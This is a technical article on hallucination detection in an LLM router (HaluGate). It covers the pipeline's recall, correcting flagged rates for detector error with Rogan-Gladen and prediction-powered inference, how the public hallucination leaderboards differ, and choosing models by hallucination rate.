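The formula includes detection time for every factual request, but the detector runs only when there is a context. If 60% of all requests have one, the average time for short records is 37 milliseconds with the gate and 38 without it, so the gate saves almost nothing. The router could save more time by checking for a context first, which takes a millisecond, and skipping the gate when there is none. But without the gate, it couldn't determine which of those answers to label as unverified.

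Skipping the detector on some answers also saves less time when the detector is fast. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector from the same project that reads up to 32,000 tokens and checks a 16,000-token input in about 32 milliseconds. Stopping after 16 of the encoder's 22 layers reduces this to 24 milliseconds, about a quarter less, while still checking every answer, but it lowers the F1 for whole answers from 95.5% to 92.8% on the paper's validation set.

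Ten milliseconds is hardly noticeable when an answer takes at least 5 seconds to write, so preventing false alarms on creative writing is the better reason to have a gate.

### The 72.2% claim

vLLM claims that the gate produces "a 72.2% efficiency gain" when about 35% of requests are non-factual. Skipping 35% of checks can't save more than 35% of the cost of checking, even if the gate itself is free. With the published times, the saving is between 16% and 32%.

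The post doesn't show how the 72.2% figure was calculated. It may describe only the skipped requests, since replacing a 45-millisecond detector pass with a 12-millisecond gate saves 73%. Or it may include requests with no context. If only 43% of factual requests had context, the detector would run on 28% of all requests, but missing context would account for more of that reduction than the gate.

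Liu, Chen and colleagues claim, more reasonably, that the gate halves the cost of the later stages when half of the requests are factual. But tianpan.co's *Building a Hallucination Detection Pipeline for Production LLMs* (2026) repeats the higher figure, stating that filtering out about 35% of requests cuts detection costs by over 70%.

The two accounts also give different speeds for the gate. vLLM reports a median of 12 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, while Liu, Chen and colleagues report 55 milliseconds on an A100, a data-center GPU that should be much faster. The larger number may include delays from other classifiers on the same GPU, but neither source explains the difference.

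If the gate takes 55 milliseconds and the other times stay the same, short records take an average of 97 milliseconds with the gate and 64 without it. The gate would then save time only if fewer than 14% of requests were factual. However, the router can run the gate at the same time as its domain classifier, which takes 60 milliseconds on the same hardware. If the operator needs the domain classifier anyway, the gate adds computation but no waiting time.

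### How many errors the whole pipeline catches

HaluGate flags an error only if the gate sends the request on, a grounding context is present and the detector marks the error. The recall of the combined system is the product of these three rates:

0.95 × 0.60 × 0.53 = 0.30

The first two numbers are assumptions. LLM Semantic Router reports an F1 of 0.965 for the gate but no separate recall, and the share of errors that occur in answers with a context will vary widely between services. The 0.53 is the detector's recall from the filter example. Out of 1,000 errors in answers that need checking:

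| What happens | Errors | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| The gate skips the check | 50 | No warning |
| There is no grounding context | 380 | An "unverified" label |
| The detector misses the error | 268 | No warning |
| The entailment check wrongly drops the flag (assumed 5%) | 15 | No warning |
| The flag survives | 287 | A warning or a block |

The 283 errors that the detector misses or the filter drops may be the most harmful, because HaluGate did check those answers. A user or an application could easily take the lack of a warning to mean the answer is correct.

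The 0.53 is probably the share of unsupported text that the detector marks. If the operator only needs to know whether an answer contains an error, LettuceDetect-large's 78% recall on whole answers is the better figure, and the product rises to 0.44.

Other adjustments lower the combined recall. Models probably make more errors when they answer from memory. If errors are three times as common without a context, and 60% of requests have one, then only a third of errors occur where the detector can run, and recall is 0.17. If instead a third of all errors are in code and summaries, which the gate tends to skip, the original 0.30 falls to 0.20.

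The pipeline could do even worse on long documents. Liu, He and colleagues tested detectors on 337 answers, half of which had injected errors, with contexts averaging about 17,500 tokens. A detector limited to 8,000 tokens truncated 95% of the inputs and had a recall of 0.06, compared with 0.55 for their new model. They attribute the low recall to evidence outside the window. But missing evidence should produce more flags, so the truncation may also have cut off the answer. With a recall of 0.06, the whole pipeline would catch about 3% of errors.

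The newer detectors do little for ordinary prose. LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B has a span recall of 0.55 on RAGTruth, about the same as LettuceDetect-large.

Under the original assumptions, a perfect gate would raise combined recall only from 0.30 to 0.32. A detector that caught 80% of errors would raise it to 0.46, and providing context for 90% of the errors instead of 60% would raise it to 0.45. Better detectors are hard to build, but an operator can often add a document search for factual questions that arrive without evidence, so the supply of context is usually the first thing to improve.

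## From flags to a hallucination rate for each model

An operator who runs several models can count HaluGate's flags for each one and compare them. The simplest measure is the *flagged rate*:

flagged rate = responses with at least one flag / responses that the detector checked

A hallucination rate computed from a detector's flags is an estimate of the model's *true hallucination rate*, the share of its responses that actually contain an unsupported span. Today's detectors are so inaccurate that ranking two models by this estimate can easily put them in the wrong order.

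### What the flagged rate leaves out

Suppose a model writes 10,000 responses. The gate passes 6,500 of the requests, but only 3,900 of those have a grounding context, so the detector checks 3,900 responses. It flags 390 of them, so the flagged rate is 390/3,900, or 10%.

Dividing by all 10,000 responses would give 3.9%, but that would count the 6,100 unchecked responses as free of hallucinations. A model could then lower its rate just by calling fewer tools.

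Dividing by checked responses can also skew comparisons between models, because in live traffic the model usually decides whether to call a tool and so influences which of its responses are checked. If one model looks up every date and another looks up only obscure ones, the second model's checked responses will be about harder questions. Its flagged rate could then be higher even if both models hallucinate equally often on the same questions. It helps to report the share of responses checked, here 39%, next to the flagged rate.

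The rate also depends on the detector's threshold and on whether the operator counts flags before or after the entailment check, so these settings have to be the same for every model. Longer answers have more chances to trigger a flag, which raises the rate for wordy models.

### Fixed questions or live traffic

vLLM proposes using HaluGate offline to compare models. The operator takes a set of questions with contexts, either from a public benchmark such as HotpotQA or from the company's own data, and has each model answer all of them. The detector and the entailment check mark and grade the unsupported spans as usual, and the operator adds up the hallucination rate, the proportion of contradictions and the results for each category. The gate plays no part, so every model has the same denominator. vLLM describes this workflow but gives no results from it.

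kluster.ai's *LLM Hallucination Detection Leaderboard* follows nearly the same procedure with the company's own detector. It gives 17 models 10,000 questions from HaluEval, each with a passage, and divides the number of hallucinated outputs by the number of prompts. The rates run from 1.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 10.6% for Mistral Nemo, with no correction for the detector's mistakes.

The leaderboard also tested 12 models with the passage in the same message as the question and with it in the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions. All 12 had a higher hallucination rate when the passage was in the system prompt. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 2.1% to 4.6% and DeepSeek-R1 from 2.3% to 3.5%, so the layout changed which of the two ranked better. An offline test should therefore use the same prompt layout as the service.

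Live traffic contains users' real requests, but each model answers different ones. Offline tests give every model the same requests, although a public benchmark may not resemble the service's requests, and models may have seen its answers in training. The best compromise is probably to save a random sample of real requests with their contexts and have every model answer all of them.

### Correcting for the detector's errors

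Let π be the true hallucination rate and f the flagged rate. A flagged response is either a real hallucination that the detector caught or a clean response that it wrongly flagged, so

f = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for π gives

π = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Sensitivity and specificity here refer to whole responses, not tokens.

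The correction matters most when the detector works better on one model's answers than on another's. Suppose two models each write 10,000 checked responses:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with a hallucination | 1,000 (10%) | 800 (8%) |
| Sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Hallucinations flagged | 600 | 680 |
| Specificity | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Clean responses flagged | 270 | 460 |
| Flagged rate | 8.7% | 11.4% |
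| Corrected rate | 0.057 / 0.57 = 10% | 0.064 / 0.80 = 8% |

Model A hallucinates more but has the lower flagged rate, because the detector misses 40% of its hallucinations. This could easily happen if A's errors are subtler. More data wouldn't correct the ranking. With 10,000 responses from each model, the sampling error on the 2.7-point gap is only about 0.8 points, so the operator would be wrongly confident that A hallucinates less.

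Measuring the detector's error rates once and using them for every model cannot change the models' ranking, because every flagged rate goes through the same increasing formula. With the averages of the values above, 0.725 and 0.96, the corrected rates would be 6.9% for A and 10.8% for B. The order is still wrong, and the gap has grown from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this. LLM judges marked exam answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B as right or wrong. On biology questions, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

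The denominator of the correction formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for guessing. Dividing by a small J magnifies errors in the inputs. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and using the same error rates across models only if their J values are close.

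But similar values of J are not enough. In the math part of the same test, the difference in J between the models was within the margin of error, yet the shared correction turned a near tie into a clear 8.9-point deficit for Gemma. Two models can also have the same J with different error rates. For example, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 give a J of 0.75, as do 0.85 and 0.90.

When hallucinations are rare, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. Take a detector with 78% sensitivity and 90% specificity, roughly LettuceDetect-large's results on whole answers, and a model with a true rate of 4%. The flagged rate is 12.7%, and three quarters of the flags are false. The table below shows the corrected rate if the operator uses these two values but the detector's real specificity on this model is slightly different:

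| Real specificity | Flagged rate | Corrected rate (true rate 4%) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12.7% | 4.0% |
| 91% | 11.8% | 2.6% |
| 92% | 10.8% | 1.2% |
| 93% | 9.8% | −0.2% |

A one-point error in specificity shifts the estimated hallucination rate by 1.4 points, more than the difference between many pairs of good models. A ten-point error in sensitivity would shift it by only 0.6 points.

Averaging a detector's probabilities instead of counting flags doesn't avoid the problem. Rathmayr and colleagues report that their probes' probabilities were off by 7 to 9 points on average across all answers, and by up to 12 points on a single type of task.

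### Adding human labels

To estimate the detector's error rates on a model's responses, people have to label a random sample of those responses, including unflagged ones. Labeling only the flagged responses would measure the detector's precision but not how many hallucinations it missed.

The error rates from such a sample are themselves uncertain, so the corrected rate needs a confidence interval that takes this into account. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, base theirs on this variance:

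variance = [f(1 − f)/n + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / J²

Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, n is the number of responses the detector checked, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labeled responses with and without a hallucination. The 95% interval is roughly the corrected rate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. In simulations with 10,000 repetitions, Lee and colleagues' version of this interval, which adds small adjustments, contained the true value close to 95% of the time.

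Running the detector on more responses shrinks only the first term. The other two depend on the number of human labels. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labels give an interval ten percentage points wide, which is much too wide to distinguish models with rates of 4% and 5%.

If people have to label a random sample anyway, the operator could ignore the detector and use the share of hallucinations in that sample. This is often more accurate than the Rogan-Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that, when the true rate is 5%, a detector with equal sensitivity and specificity would need about 96% on both for the correction to do better than the same number of human labels alone. They made the same kind of comparison for seven LLM judges, using human votes on chatbot answers. None was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close.

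*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses both sources of information. It starts from the human rate and adjusts it with the flags:

estimate = h + λ × (f_all − f_sample)

Here h is the hallucination rate that people found in the labeled sample, f_sample is the flagged rate in that sample, and f_all is the flagged rate in a much larger unlabeled set. If the sample has a higher flagged rate than the larger set, it probably has a higher hallucination rate too, so the formula lowers the estimate. The original method sets λ to 1. A refinement called PPI++ chooses the λ that gives the estimate the smallest variance.

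Suppose people label 1,000 of model B's responses and find hallucinations in 8.4%. The detector flags 12.0% of this sample but 11.4% of 10,000 other responses, a difference of 0.6 points. The best λ is about 0.53, so the estimate is 8.4 − 0.53 × 0.6, or about 8.1%. With a useless detector, λ would be close to 0 and the estimate would be close to the 8.4% that people found.

These are the expected results for models A and B, calculated for 1,000 human labels and 10,000 other responses per model:

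| Method | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw flagged rate | 8.7% ± 0.6 | 11.4% ± 0.6 | −2.7 ± 0.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | 10% ± 2.6 | 8% ± 2.0 | 2 ± 3.3 |
| Human labels alone | 10% ± 1.9 | 8% ± 1.7 | 2 ± 2.5 |
| PPI++ | 10% ± 1.5 | 8% ± 1.3 | 2 ± 2.0 |

With 1,000 human labels, PPI++ is about as precise as 1,500 to 1,700 human labels used alone, but 2,000 labels in total would barely be enough to establish that model A is worse. The raw flagged rate has by far the narrowest interval, and it is the only method that wrongly shows A as the better model.

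PPI++ also did best in Fiedler's comparison, but on the biology questions with Mistral Large as judge, it estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, and its interval excluded the true value. Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections gave an interval more than 100 points wide.

PPI needs a labeled sample that resembles current traffic. Lee and colleagues show that PPI estimates become biased if the true rate has changed since people labeled the sample, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction stays valid as long as the detector's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. That makes Rogan-Gladen useful for tracking one model between rounds of labeling. A new version of the model may also change the detector's sensitivity and specificity, in which case both methods need new labels.

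Neither method can fix errors in the human labels. The relabeling of RAGTruth showed how much those labels depend on the annotators' strictness, so anyone publishing a rate should state the standard the annotators applied. Under Fiedler's checklist, reports should also include the correction method, the detector's error rates with intervals, and whether the same error rates were used for all models.

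### When models get different requests

Even perfect measurements can rank models wrongly if the models handle different work. Suppose A makes errors in 10% of medical responses and 2% of general ones, while B makes errors in 12% and 3%. A is better at both, but most of its requests are medical:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on medical requests | 10% | 12% |
| Error rate on general requests | 2% | 3% |
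| Share of its requests that are medical | 80% | 20% |
| Overall error rate | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4% | 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8% |
| Error rate if half of requests were medical | 6.0% | 7.5% |

This is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. A router makes this likely because, if it sends the hardest requests to the strongest model, that model may well have the highest overall hallucination rate.

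The last row of the table shows the remedy, *standardization*. The operator chooses one mix of requests and calculates what each model's rate would be on that mix:

standardized rate = sum over categories of (share of the category in the chosen mix × the model's rate in that category)

The service's total traffic is usually a sensible mix of categories to use. Detectors also do better on some tasks than on others, so the operator should correct for detector errors within each category before combining the categories.

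Standardization requires enough responses from every model in every category. If B answered only 200 medical requests, its 12% error rate would have an interval of about ±4.5 points. If it answered none, we would have no medical error rate for B to use in the formula.

It also adjusts only for categories the operator has defined. "Medical" could include simple questions about opening hours and difficult ones about drug interactions, and the router may send mainly the difficult ones to A. Assigning a small share of requests to models at random removes this problem, as does having both models answer the same saved requests.

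### How many responses a comparison takes

For two models with true rates p₁ and p₂, the usual formula for the number of responses per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference between equally good models to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 4% and 5%, the formula gives

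n = 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0475) / 0.0001 ≈ 6,700

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number:

| True rates | Responses per model |
|---|---|
| 4% and 8% | 550 |
| 8% and 10% | 3,200 |
| 4% and 5% | 6,700 |
| 4% and 4.5% | 25,500 |

These numbers apply only if every response is labeled correctly. With the detector from the specificity example, true hallucination rates of 4% and 5% would produce flagged rates of 12.7% and 13.4%. Distinguishing those would take about 38,500 responses per model, which is practical with a fast detector, but the comparison is valid only if the detector has exactly the same error rates on both models. If its specificity differed by one percentage point between them, the resulting error would be larger than the difference the operator wants to measure.

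Comparing two models takes fewer questions when both answer the same ones, because they tend to fail on the same questions. If half of the better model's errors are on questions the other model also gets wrong, about 3,900 questions are enough to distinguish a 4% hallucination rate from a 5% one.

### Public rankings

Operators who can't collect thousands of labels may turn to published rankings. Three well-known ones, from Vectara, Google DeepMind and Artificial Analysis, measure different things.

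Vectara, a company that sells a hallucination detector called HHEM, has models summarize about 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Vectara excludes articles that a model refuses to summarize from its hallucination rate, and separately reports the share of articles the model did summarize.

FACTS Grounding gives models 1,719 requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain that a response fails if even one informative claim lacks support in the prompt. It also fails if it evades the request, so a model can't score well with vague answers. Half of the requests are private. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the platform Kaggle holds the private sets and runs the tests.

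AA-Omniscience comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 short factual questions, which models answer without any documents or tools. The models are told to answer only if they are confident. Another model grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted, and

hallucination rate = incorrect / (partly correct + incorrect + not attempted)

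This is the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. Correct answers don't appear in the formula.

| | Vectara | FACTS Grounding | AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarize an article | Answer a request about a document | Answer a question from memory |
| Counts against the model | HHEM score below 0.5 | One unsupported claim, or an evasive response | A wrong answer |
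| Refusals | Left out | Count as failures | Lower the hallucination rate |
| Published figure | Share of summaries with a hallucination | Share of responses that pass | Share of failures that are wrong answers |

The treatment of refusals alone can change a comparison completely. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tested two models that each answered 38.8% of its questions correctly. Llama 3.1 8B gave wrong answers to 30.0% and declined the rest, while Gemma 2 9B gave wrong answers to 58.7% and declined very few. Applying each ranking's rule to these numbers gives:

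| Rule | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 30% | 59% |
| Leave out refusals (Vectara) | 44% | 60% |
| Count refusals as failures (FACTS Grounding) | 61% | 61% |
| Wrong answers as a share of failures (AA-Omniscience) | 49% | 96% |

The two models are tied under one rule and almost 50 points apart under another.

Leaving out refusals also rewards a model for avoiding difficult material. Vectara's top 25 list included only models that answered at least 95% of articles. But a model that would hallucinate on 10 of 100 articles could still refuse five of those ten and lower its rate from 10% to 5.3%.

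AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate is especially easy to misread. In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model, with 79% of questions answered correctly. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, was 67, so it answered about 12% incorrectly. That is about 57% of the 21% it didn't get right, and this share is its hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rates, at 4%, followed by the tiny LFM3-1.7B at 8%. In an earlier version of the list, a model with about a billion parameters had the lowest rate, at 1%. A small model can get a low rate by declining nearly every question it can't answer, even if it can answer very few. The net score is a better guide to overall usefulness because it also rewards correct answers.

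The FACTS and Vectara results that follow are mostly from late 2025, so they say more about how the rankings differ than about which model is best now. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, report the results of the second version of FACTS Grounding:

| Model | FACTS Grounding: responses that pass | Vectara: summaries with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% ± 2.0 | |
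| GPT-5 | 69.6% ± 2.1 | Over 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% ± 2.1 | 13.6% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% ± 2.3 | Over 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | | 3.3% |

By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led FACTS Grounding with 76.2%, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko. The scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are too close to separate with 1,719 requests.

Gemini 3 Pro was among the top four of 15 models on FACTS Grounding but missed Vectara's top 25, where the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite came first. This is probably partly because the tasks differ. Vectara's test involves only short summaries, which suits a model that stays close to the text. FACTS Grounding requires long responses to varied requests, which a weaker model may fail to fulfill. The stricter rule also explains why nearly a third of Gemini 3 Pro's responses fail on FACTS Grounding.

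The checkers are another source of disagreement. By their published definitions, all three rankings use the checker's verdicts without a Rogan-Gladen or similar correction. Jacovi and colleagues tested the three judges for the first version of FACTS Grounding against human labels. With the prompts they chose, the judges passed 32% to 56% of the ungrounded responses and failed 5% to 17% of the grounded ones. Their J was therefore only 0.38 to 0.51, so a real gap of ten points between two models would appear as about four or five. Cheng and colleagues describe the judges in the second version as significantly improved.

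The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports that fine-tuned detectors like HHEM struggle on FaithBench, a set of difficult summaries with human labels. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, which includes work done at Vectara, therefore introduces a second ranking. Its judge, FaithJudge, evaluates each response using other models' responses to the same article, in which people have marked the hallucinations. This method agrees better with human judgments, but it works only for articles that people have already annotated.

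Vectara and FACTS Grounding measure the relevant skill for a service that answers from supplied documents. AA-Omniscience is more informative about the answers that HaluGate labels as unverified, where the model relies only on its memory.

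## Using hallucination rates to choose models

An operator can test several models offline and pick one, have a router choose models based on a running record of how often the detector flags each one's answers, or retry with another model when an answer is flagged. Offline testing is the safest option because every model answers the same questions and people can check a sample before anything changes. With a running record, the router directs live traffic using flags that nobody has checked. Retrying requires only the detector's result for one answer, not a hallucination rate.

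### Picking a model from an offline test

In the router's own paper, Liu and colleagues treat model selection as a trade-off between quality and cost. The router chooses the model with the highest

score = quality − λ × cost

where λ sets how much quality the operator would give up to save one unit of cost. An operator who cares about hallucinations can subtract a second penalty:

score = quality − λ × cost − μ × hallucination rate

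In this invented example, the second penalty changes the choice:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, from 0 to 1 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Cost per 1,000 requests | $2 | $12 |
| Hallucination rate | 8% | 3% |
| Score with λ = 0.005 and no second penalty | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Score with μ = 1 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

The large model is the better choice for any μ above 0.2. Setting μ to 1 means that a hallucinated response is penalized as much as the full difference between the worst and best quality scores. A medical service might reasonably set μ much higher.

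At μ = 1, the large model is the better choice whenever its hallucination rate is more than one point below the small model's. The five-point gap here leaves some room for error, but a two-point gap would be too small, because a one-point error in the detector's estimated specificity can shift a corrected rate by more than a point.

The quality score may already reflect hallucinations. If graders marked down answers for invented facts, the second penalty counts those errors twice, so the operator should either lower μ or measure quality by something else, such as completeness.

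*LLMRank* (2025) found that many routing methods send most queries to the best model at a given cost instead of adapting to each prompt. An operator could get much the same result by testing models offline, picking that one, and repeating the test when a provider releases a new version.

### A running estimate for each model

A running record of flagged responses could show a change in a model's hallucination rate between tests. But early counts are unreliable, and a model with no flags in its first 10 responses may still have a hallucination rate above zero.

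The standard solution is a *Beta distribution*, which describes uncertainty about a rate. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b) and works roughly as if the operator had already seen a flagged responses and b clean ones. Suppose the operator starts every model at Beta(2, 38). This starting belief, or *prior*, has a mean of 5% and the weight of 40 responses. After F flags in N checked responses, the distribution becomes Beta(2 + F, 38 + N − F), so

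estimated rate = (2 + F) / (40 + N)

| Flags so far | Raw rate | Estimated rate | Cautious bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None checked | | 5.0% | 11.6% |
| 0 in 10 | 0% | 4.0% | 9.3% |
| 3 in 40 | 7.5% | 6.3% | 11.2% |
| 60 in 2,000 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.7% |

The cautious bound is the 95th percentile of the distribution, so the rate has a 5% chance of being higher. The prior pulls the estimate noticeably towards 5% with 40 responses, but has little effect with 2,000.

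These rates are the share of answers the detector flags, not the share that actually contain hallucinations. A detector that flags 10% of answers without hallucinations couldn't produce a rate as low as 3%, so the example uses a stricter count, such as counting only contradictions.

Evidence should count for less as it ages, because models and traffic change. One simple method is to multiply F and N by 0.98 each day before adding the new counts, which halves the weight of a response after about 34 days.

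Decay is a poor way to handle a new model version, though. Suppose the model with 60 flags in 2,000 responses gets an update that raises its flagged rate to 8%, and the next 500 responses contain 40 flags. Without decay, the estimate is 102/2,540, or 4.0%. If the old responses count for a quarter as much as the new ones, it is 57/1,040, or 5.5%. A fresh record for the new version gives 42/540, or 7.8%, which is close to the true 8%. The router therefore has to record exactly which version wrote each response.

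Separate records for each subject are useful in principle, since a model may be reliable on history and poor on law, but they leave much less data in each record. Five models and the router's 14 subjects make 70 records, so a service that checks 3,900 responses a day would add about 56 to each record on average. Distinguishing a 4% rate from a 5% rate takes about 6,700 correctly labeled responses per model, which would take four months to collect at this pace. With a daily decay of 0.98, the total weight of a record would never exceed that of 2,800 responses, which is too few to distinguish the two rates.

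The records would also mix subjects, because the domain classifier classified only 60% of casually worded prompts correctly. A sensible compromise is to start each subject's prior at the model's overall hallucination rate, so that its estimate moves away from that rate only after a fair amount of evidence.

### Why the router has to explore

If the router always chose the model with the lowest cautious bound, the model with 3 flags in 40 responses would never get another request. Its bound is 11.2%, compared with 3.7% for the established model, and it cannot fall without new requests. This rule could exclude a good model, since one with a flagged rate of 2% would get three or more flags in its first 40 responses about 5% of the time.

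*Thompson sampling* avoids this by adding randomness. For each request, the router draws one random rate from each model's Beta distribution and uses the model with the lowest draw. The established model's draws stay close to 3%. The newer model's draws vary widely and are lower than the established model's about 10% of the time, so it gets about 10% of requests. If it then improves to 8 flags in 400 responses, it gets more than 80% of requests. If it does badly, its share falls towards zero because it no longer has a realistic chance of being better.

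The users who receive those answers bear the risk. For medical or legal requests, it would be better to have the new model answer copies of real requests without showing anyone its answers, although the operator then pays for two answers to each request.

### What the vLLM Semantic Router has built

Liu and colleagues list Thompson sampling among the router's thirteen selection algorithms, but it updates its Beta distributions from users' preferences, not from HaluGate's flags. They also describe the router as a closed-loop control system. Hallucination detection, user feedback and response times are the sensors, and a controller adjusts the priorities and model weights to improve future responses. HaluGate's flags would be part of the feedback the controller uses.

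The software is more limited. According to vLLM Semantic Router's *Harden the Router Learning runtime contract* (2026), the adaptive component, Router Learning, runs a protection check, then a strategy that may change the chosen model, then a second protection step that governs the switch. The default strategy is `routing_sampling`. By July 2026 the public settings no longer included the older bandit and Elo methods, which learned from feedback.

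vLLM Semantic Router's *Router Learning adaptation, protection, experience, and recipe-learning roadmap* (2026) limits live learning to choosing among models that the operator has already approved. Changes to the routing rules themselves have to go through offline review. The roadmap also lists durable storage as unfinished, so Router Learning can't yet be relied on to keep a long record through restarts.

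The project described how HaluGate might feed into this in vLLM Semantic Router's *feat* (2026), a feature request from 15 July that is issue 2542 on its public tracker. The router already stored HaluGate results in its replay records, which log how it handled each request. But no production component turned those results into a reputation for each model and subject. The records also didn't reliably identify the model version, which is the problem in the 8% example above.

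The issue set sensible conditions for building a reputation system. Each result must record the versions of the model, the subject categories and the routing policy. Reputations need minimum sample sizes, decay and a measure of uncertainty, and sparse or stale evidence must not cause confident changes. A reputation can't override access rules, hard safety rules or the list of approved models. The system must first run in *shadow mode*, where it logs the choices it would have made without acting on them.

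These conditions deal well with small samples and outdated evidence. They also include evaluator drift and a warning that correlation is not a causal estimate of quality. But none explicitly requires measuring the detector's error rates for each model, which matters most for a fair comparison.

A 2 August 2026 copy of the issue shows it as closed, with no comments or stated reason. Developers close issues when they finish the work, move it elsewhere or drop it, so it is unclear whether the project built the component.

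vLLM's *Beyond a Single Model*, a plan from the same month, relies on checks instead of reputations. It proposes several names that an application can call as if each were one model, while the router coordinates the real models behind each name. One of them, `mom-v1-halu`, requires grounding checks and "fail-closed fallback". Failing closed normally means that an answer doesn't go through if the check fails or can't run.

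Failing closed could stop many more errors than a warning does. In the earlier example of 1,000 errors, HaluGate flagged 287, and another 380 were in answers with no grounding context. A fail-closed service would stop both groups, 667 errors in total. But it would also have to withhold or replace every correct factual answer given without context, so it would be practical only with a good document search.

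### How the loop can learn the wrong lesson

Liu and colleagues argue that standard results guarantee a limit on the loop's *regret*, the total quality lost over T requests compared with the best fixed policy in hindsight. They state that regret grows in proportion to √T. Going from 10,000 requests to a million would then multiply the total loss by only 10, so the loss per request would fall to a tenth.

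That holds only if the reward the router learns from measures quality. Model A from the discussion of flagged rates hallucinates two percentage points more often than model B but gets fewer flags, so a router that minimizes flags will settle on A. Its regret per request, measured in flags, goes to zero, but it keeps producing two extra hallucinations per hundred requests, or about 20,000 per million. The cautious bound and Thompson sampling don't help, because more data only confirms that A gets fewer flags.

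The available detectors are inaccurate enough to make such reversals plausible. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, no detector reached an F1 of 0.7 on benchmarks of natural errors, even though some had thresholds chosen to maximize F1. On RAGTruth, LettuceDetect-large was also noticeably better at detecting hallucinations in some models' answers than in others.

Even with an accurate detector, choosing models by hallucination rate favors those that say little of their own. As in the public rankings, a model can lower its rate by refusing difficult questions, and one that copies the record word for word gets an even lower rate. The best remedy is a *quality floor*, a minimum share of requests that a model has to answer usefully before its hallucination rate is considered. The operator has to measure usefulness separately, since a hallucination detector can't distinguish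 helpful answers from evasive ones.

User feedback can't easily fill that gap. vLLM Semantic Router's TruthLens proposal suggested using Thompson sampling to choose how thoroughly to check and correct answers, and treating a lack of negative feedback as success. But a user who doesn't know when the Eiffel Tower was built won't complain if told it was 1950. The project's later research plan corrects this, stating that silence is not sufficient evidence of quality.

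A router also influences the data it learns from. Nearly all the evidence comes from the models it selects most often, so a model that scored poorly early on by chance keeps its poor record. If the router sends the hardest requests to a model because of its low hallucination rate, that rate will rise unless the operator standardizes the traffic mix, and the router may then move those requests to a worse model.

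The most reliable remedy is to assign a small share of requests at random and have people label a random sample of the responses. If the router also stores the probability with which it chose each model, the operator can correct for unequal selection in the rest of the data. A response from a model that had a 10% chance of getting the request counts as ten responses, and one from a model with a 90% chance counts as about 1.1. The correction fails if a model had no chance of being chosen, which is another reason to keep assigning some requests at random.

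Operators also need a *fixed baseline*, a share of traffic that always goes to the model they picked offline. The project's research plan requires comparisons with both a static choice and `routing_sampling` before anyone tries more complex strategies. If the benefit is small, such a comparison needs many labels. Showing that the loop reduced the true rate from 5% to 4% would again take about 6,700 human-labeled responses in each group, so many services could run the loop for months without being able to show that it helps.

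Shadow mode is cheaper, but it doesn't show whether a new policy would lead to better answers. The router's June 2026 release, which vLLM (2026) calls Themis, lets operators run a policy in shadow, activate it and revert it. A shadow run shows how often the new policy would choose another model, but it doesn't produce that model's answers. To compare answers, an operator could sample the requests where the policies disagree and have both models answer them. This could take far fewer labels than comparing the models on all traffic.

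### Retrying a flagged answer

Retrying avoids many of these problems because the router doesn't have to rank models by their flags. Liu and colleagues include a similar method, AutoMix, which starts with the cheapest model, asks it to rate its own answer, and moves to a more capable model if the rating is too low. An operator could replace the self-rating with HaluGate's detector.

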